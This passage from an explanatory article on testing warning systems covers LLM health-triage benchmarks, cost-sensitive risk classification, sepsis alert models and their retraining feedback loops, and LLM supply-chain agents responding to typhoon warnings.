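Free-text answers often contain a plan instead of a single recommendation. Given the DKA patient's symptoms alone, the models typically told him to check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up in DKA) immediately and to see a doctor that day. They told him to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded C, which counts as a missed emergency.

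However, the other version of this case gives the patient's glucose as 320, more than three times the top of the normal range. If he followed the advice, he would take a reading and leave for the emergency room, but he could lose hours if he put off the test or misread the meter. A single letter can't distinguish good conditional advice from a dangerous delay, because the outcome depends on what the patient finds and does next.

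By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% contained a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore recommend writing the patient's replies in advance and scoring the advice that follows. For the DKA patient, a tester could write one script with a high reading, one with a normal reading and one in which he has no meter. The advisor should send him to the emergency room if the reading is high or he has no meter, and the tester could also count the questions it asks first.

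Doctors disagree about the correct answer in the asthma case. The three physicians in the original study accepted only the emergency room as correct. The physician who audited the replication thought other advice was also defensible for a patient who could speak in full sentences. That physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but this was one person's view of a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. The free-text answers about this patient mostly said to get care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room, so recording them as "within 24–48 hours" makes them look less urgent than they were.

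Removing test results can also change the right advice. In the original study, ChatGPT Health always advised staying at home when told that a patient with a sore throat had tested negative for strep. Without the test result, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, and the study counted these answers as too urgent. But a patient who hasn't been tested is more likely to have strep than one who tested negative. Advice should be judged on the evidence available, so the doctors should have reconsidered the correct answer for each version.

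Missing information does seem to make the task harder, as Ramaswamy and colleagues expected. In the replication, 84.7% of free-text answers were acceptable when the case included test results and 72.6% when it did not. Ramaswamy's team doesn't seem to have published a separate reply to the replication, but according to Mount Sinai, they plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

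Choosing between C and D requires judging how likely the patient is to be in danger and how much risk justifies a trip to the emergency room. An advisor that chooses the wrong letter may have misjudged either. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their decisions when told how serious each kind of mistake is.

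They gave four open-weight models the medical details of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes within five years was high or low. The prompts stated the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three wordings. The formula for the warning threshold shows how far the decisions should move:

| Stated costs | Say "high" when the risk is above |
|---|---|
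| A miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm | 4.8% |
| A miss is twice as costly | 33% |
| A false alarm is twice as costly as a miss | 67% |
| A false alarm is 20 times as costly | 95% |

Raising the penalty for a miss from 2 to 20 should therefore move a model toward "high", and the same increase for a false alarm should move it toward "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved in the correct direction both times. These were the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original wording. Both failed when Liu and colleagues described the same penalties in other words. With one wording, Qwen-2.5-32B moved toward "low" when the penalty for a miss rose. In many of the failures, raising either penalty moved the answers in the same direction.

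The models represented the information they needed but rarely combined it correctly. Liu and colleagues could use the models' internal activity to separate women who later developed diabetes from those who did not, about as well as standard statistical methods can (AUC of about 0.83). They could also use it to tell which mistake the prompt had described as worse.

When the prompt did not specify how harmful a missed case or a false alarm would be, all four models tended to warn. They flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. Whether that is too many false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

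These are older models, and they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so newer ones may do better. The data came from a single set of patients, and the test checked only whether decisions moved in the right direction, not whether they moved far enough. Still, telling an advisor that "a miss is 20 times worse" may not set the right threshold. It may be safer to ask the advisor for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold, as long as the probability is calibrated.

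### Building a fairer test

A better test would start with many different emergencies. If an advisor handled 60 randomly chosen emergencies correctly, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a miss. Variants of the same case can help check consistency, but they can't replace new cases.

Newer tests are still small by this standard. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three models on breathing problems and scored 50 high-risk answers from each. The advice was not urgent enough in 8% of the answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Even if the 50 answers were independent, the 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5 would run from about 2% to 19%.

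Each emergency in the test also needs a similar harmless case, because a test with only emergencies rewards alarmism. The ChatGPT Health study included harmless cases, but a sore throat is easy to tell from an asthma attack. A closer match would be a patient with the same wheezing who recovered after one dose from an inhaler. False alarms matter because most users are not in danger, and when emergencies are rare, most warnings from even a fairly good advisor can be false.

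The tester should then present each case in several formats, including a letter, free text and a scripted conversation, and report how much the results differ. OpenAI already tests its models on realistic health conversations, using physicians' scoring guides to grade the responses for accuracy, safety and appropriate escalation, among other things. Also asking the model for the probability of an emergency would help testers tell whether an error came from a poor estimate of the danger or a poor choice of threshold for escalation.

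Finally, the tester should state how much harm they assign to each kind of mistake. The percentage of correct letters counts an unnecessary appointment for a sore throat and a day's delay for a patient in respiratory failure as one error each. Finley's percentage correct had the same fault. A developer could then compare two advisors by the total harm of their mistakes, and readers who disagreed with the assigned values could substitute their own.

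## Sepsis alerts: when acting on a warning changes the outcome

Hospitals can test an advisor on real patients as well as on written cases, and they usually learn within days who became seriously ill. Hundreds of US hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so developers of such software have plenty of outcomes to learn from. But when an alert leads to successful treatment, it can look like a false alarm in the records because the patient never became seriously ill.

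### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With alerts set at a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

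Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

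The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it could use only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

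Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each system set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

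The figures look worse for staff who need to know whether sepsis is coming soon. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would leave far fewer, but most of those would still be false.

### TREWS and the evidence that alerts help

A rival system from Johns Hopkins, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a better record. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it produced 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The version in use waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting, which probably made the alerts more convincing but delayed some of them. Because clinicians had seen the alert before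 they confirmed the diagnosis, the 38% may be somewhat high.

Mirugwe writes that a prospective trial of TREWS found lower mortality and faster antibiotic treatment. But the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies that study as a cohort study, meaning researchers followed patients without assigning alerts at random. Patients whose doctors responded quickly may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be. Epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026.

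Randomized trials of other systems give clearer evidence that alerts change what doctors do. In a Thai trial described in the same review, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial of reminder pages about 1,377 patients at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. The full recommended care reached 22.7% of patients when the pages were sent and 17.1% when they were not. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without them. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference of two percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on survival.

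### How a correct 10% becomes 4%

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients whose risk of sepsis without treatment is 10% and 9,000 whose risk is 1%. The model estimates both risks correctly and sends an alert for any risk above 5%. Doctors treat every patient who has an alert, and the treatment prevents 60% of cases. The high-risk group would have had 100 cases but now has 40, so a correct 10% warning is followed by sepsis only 4% of the time.

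A developer who retrains the model on these records will teach it to say 4%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop. If doctors relied on them, the cases return:

| Period | Model's forecast | Alert | Sepsis cases among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | Yes | 40 |
| After one retraining | 4% | No | 100 |
| After two retrainings | 10% | Yes | 40 |

Each year without alerts leads to 60 extra cases. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because 4% is the best forecast of what will be recorded under the alerts. The developer should have asked for the risk *without* the treatment that the alert would set off, because that is what the doctors need to know.

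Real hospitals would swing less sharply, because doctors also use their own judgment. The model may instead settle somewhere in between. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk of an illness is 50% if untreated and 10% if treated. A repeatedly retrained model might settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but the patient's risk is three times what it would have been with full treatment.

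Lenert, Matheny and Walsh made the general point in 2019 that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. In the example above, the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.61 in the first year of alerts, although the model has prevented 60 cases.

Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had organ dysfunction and doctors had ordered cultures and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order those tests and treatments. Suppose they do so for 60 of the flagged patients whose organ dysfunction has some other cause. The hospital would then record 100 cases instead of 40, and the 10% forecast would look perfect only because those 60 patients were miscounted.

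Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They note that the hospitals' sepsis rates did not change after they adopted the new model, and that the old model had already been sending alerts. This makes a sudden distortion less likely, but doesn't rule out one that the old alerts had already caused.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Some forecasts lead doctors to withhold treatment, and retraining then makes the forecasts more extreme. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients with failing lungs. The machine is scarce and risky, so a hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine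 and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance, even if the machine has since improved and could save some of them.

Tests of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients can miss the harm caused by acting on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumors because a model predicts that they will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. This widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumors, which keeps the model's AUC high.

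The mathematical results cover a simple case, in which all patients used to receive the same care and the model divides them into two groups. If nobody was treated before, and doctors now treat only the high-risk group, a fall in AUC means the model has helped and a rise means it has done harm. A developer of a sepsis alert would normally read these changes the opposite way.

They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for deciding treatment. If patients given a 10% risk had sepsis 10% of the time before the alerts and still do, the alerts haven't prevented anything. A developer who rewards calibration on records collected while the alerts are in use could therefore reward alerts that nobody acts on.

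### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn the untreated risk is to withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients and retrain only on them. These patients, whom Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call a *holdout set*, still receive ordinary care. Retraining on patients whom doctors chose not to treat after an alert isn't enough, because the doctors probably had reasons to think those patients were healthier.

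The main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk too, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Doctors would not calculate the score for women in the holdout set, and would decide as they did before it existed. Some of these women would develop pre-eclampsia that aspirin could have prevented if the score had been used. But if the set is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else.

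Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout set, the total harm from missing and inaccurate scores grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total would be about 100 times as large, so the harm per patient would fall to a tenth. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually over time and that more accurate scores lead to better care.

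Measuring the untreated risk of a rarer event requires withholding many more warnings but causes about as many extra cases. With the treatment that prevents 60% of cases, a hospital must withhold about 100 alerts to distinguish a true untreated risk of 10% from the 4% that naive retraining would give, with a gap of two standard errors. That leads to six extra cases of sepsis. For a disaster with a true risk of 0.1%, where naive retraining would give 0.04%, the same test requires withholding about 11,000 warnings and leads to about seven extra disasters. A hospital might accept six extra cases of sepsis to keep a useful model working, but no government could accept seven preventable epidemics for the same purpose.

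Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to withhold alerts from some patients, because without a holdout set the errors spread to every patient. The argument is reasonable when nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in the trial of reminder pages, or when staff can't respond to them all. It is much weaker once good evidence shows that an alert saves lives, since patients in the holdout set would be put at risk for the benefit of others. Developers also shouldn't withhold a warning when the danger is immediate and the person has no other source of help. This may be true of someone at home asking a consumer health chatbot about chest pain, whereas a hospital patient without an alert still has nurses nearby.

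A hospital can reduce the ethical problem by randomizing only the order in which wards receive the alerts. Critical Care Reviews describes a 2025 trial of electronic sepsis screening that used this design. Every ward eventually got the screening, and the wards still waiting served as the comparison. But once every ward has the alerts, the hospital no longer has a comparison group for studying later changes.

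### Silent trials and comparisons at the threshold

In a *silent trial*, the software calculates its scores but shows them to nobody. The patients' outcomes can't depend on the alerts, so the trial is a fair test of the forecasts. However, nobody benefits from the model until the trial ends. The trial also can't show whether doctors will respond well to the alerts, and its results go out of date as patients and treatments change.

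Silent trials are easiest before a hospital has any alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the old model ran with its scores hidden while the new one sent alerts. Those alerts may still have changed the outcomes used to judge the old model.

Researchers at Mount Sinai simulated this kind of interference using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They looked at retraining a model after use, creating a new model where another was already active, and using two models at once (Belli, 2023, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*). The predictions could get worse because each model changed the conditions that the others had learned from. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health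 Care Setting?*, the lead author, Akhil Vaid, calls the result a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions have affected.

A hospital that won't withhold any alerts can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 66 is probably much like one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method for a more general warning system. When staff received an alert, fewer patients needed to move to a higher level of care, but deaths did not differ significantly. The method measures the effect only near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about the patients at highest risk, nearly all of whom get alerts.

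### Estimating the risk without treatment

A developer can also try to calculate the untreated risk from ordinary records. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that forecast a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, so that a doctor might see a 10% risk without antibiotics and 4% with them. Seeing both numbers is more useful than seeing one because it shows how much the treatment would help.

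One way to build such a model is to give more weight to patients whom doctors didn't treat. Suppose doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 high-risk patients, and 32 of them develop sepsis, along with 20 of the 200 untreated patients. The overall rate is then 5.2%. Counting each untreated patient five times, so that they stand in for the whole group, gives 100 cases in 1,000, which is the correct 10%.

That calculation works only if the untreated patients were otherwise like the rest. If doctors had left these 200 untreated because they looked healthier, and their true risk was only 6%, the same method would give 6% for all the patients. The developer can adjust for anything in the records, such as age or blood pressure, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression. When doctors treat nearly everyone, each untreated patient has so much weight in the estimate that one unusual case can change it.

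The developer also needs to know who received treatment. Hospitals usually record this, though Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that some responses to a score go unrecorded. The problem is worse for an advisor that talks to the public, because its developer rarely finds out whether someone followed its advice.

### Alerts that people ignore

Mirugwe reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which he attributes to both the burden on staff and the model's errors. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, and the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a system whose warnings are more often right. But the figures don't isolate the effect of false alarms, because clinicians were also involved in designing TREWS, and acknowledging an alert isn't the same as evaluating one.

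If doctors act on only 13% of the warnings in the earlier example, 9.2% of the high-risk patients will develop sepsis. The 10% forecast then looks almost perfectly calibrated because doctors ignore most of the warnings, which also makes the model almost useless.

Designers often respond by limiting how many false alarms a system may produce. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, built a system that detects vehicles around blind corners by their sound and warns the driver an average of 1.7 seconds before they come into view. Drivers ignore a warning that sounds too often, so Xu and Sankar set a maximum false-alarm rate and chose the lowest threshold that stayed within it. The system detected as many vehicles as an earlier one and produced 42% fewer false alarms.

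Such a limit can make sense even when each false alarm does little harm. Suppose a hospital's alerts catch 60 of 100 sepsis cases and staff act on 80% of them, so 48 patients get early treatment. Lowering the threshold might catch 90 cases but produce so many false alarms that staff act on only 30%, so only 27 patients would get early treatment. The usual formula for a warning threshold leaves out this loss of attention. The limit should affect only which risks trigger an interruption, without changing the stated probabilities.

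### Typhoon warnings that made things worse

Language models can also respond badly to warnings. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) gave accurate probabilities to language models managing orders in a simulated supply chain. The chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. A separate copy of the same model ran each company, with instructions to keep the chain's total cost low.

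On day 11, a warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port. On day 15, an update raised the probability to 70% or lowered it to 30%. On day 17, the port either closed for three days or stayed open. The probabilities were correct by design. Each item in stock cost 0.5 a day, and each item owed to a customer cost 1.

A closure would cut off about 12 items, so Joo and colleagues used adding six to the importer's target stock as a simple benchmark response to a 50% warning. The table compares the models' extra orders with the benchmark's when the update pointed toward the port, and shows how having a warning system changed each chain's total cost on average. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the published costs.

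| Model | Extra orders (benchmark = 1) | Added cost | Share of added cost from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 17 (3%) | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 26 (4%) | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 62 (7%) | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 169 (16%) | 44% |

All four chains had higher average costs with warnings than without them. The increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models, whose costs rose in all ten demand patterns tested. No chain did better on average with warnings, even when the port closed.

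Part of the trouble was that every company prepared for the same shortage. Three of the four models had the retailer and the wholesaler stock up too, even though the port didn't supply them directly. Their extra orders used up the importer's goods or left the whole chain with too much stock. In the Sonnet chain, they tripled the importer's unfilled orders when the port closed. The companies also placed most of the extra orders under the first warning and couldn't cancel them, so an update that the storm was turning away came too late.

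The test left little room to do well, since even the best benchmark response, in which the importer added half the expected shortage, saved only about 1% over 1,000 demand patterns. The models also ran at low reasoning effort with one prompt wording, so they might do better in other conditions. Joo and colleagues mention another study in which language models reading hurricane forecasts often set a port's alert level too low. They suggest that their own agents overreacted because the agents ordered every day and so had another chance to add stock on each day under a warning. They advise companies to test such agents on false alarms as well as real closures.

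Stating a risk of 25% instead of 50%, so that recipients ordered less, would have helped one kind of chain and harmed another. It would have helped a chain that followed the simple benchmark rule, because that rule's best response was half the usual size. Joo and colleagues also tested a chain based on how people order in experiments. That chain adjusts its stock more slowly and did best with the full response or slightly more, so halving the stated risk would have left it underprepared.
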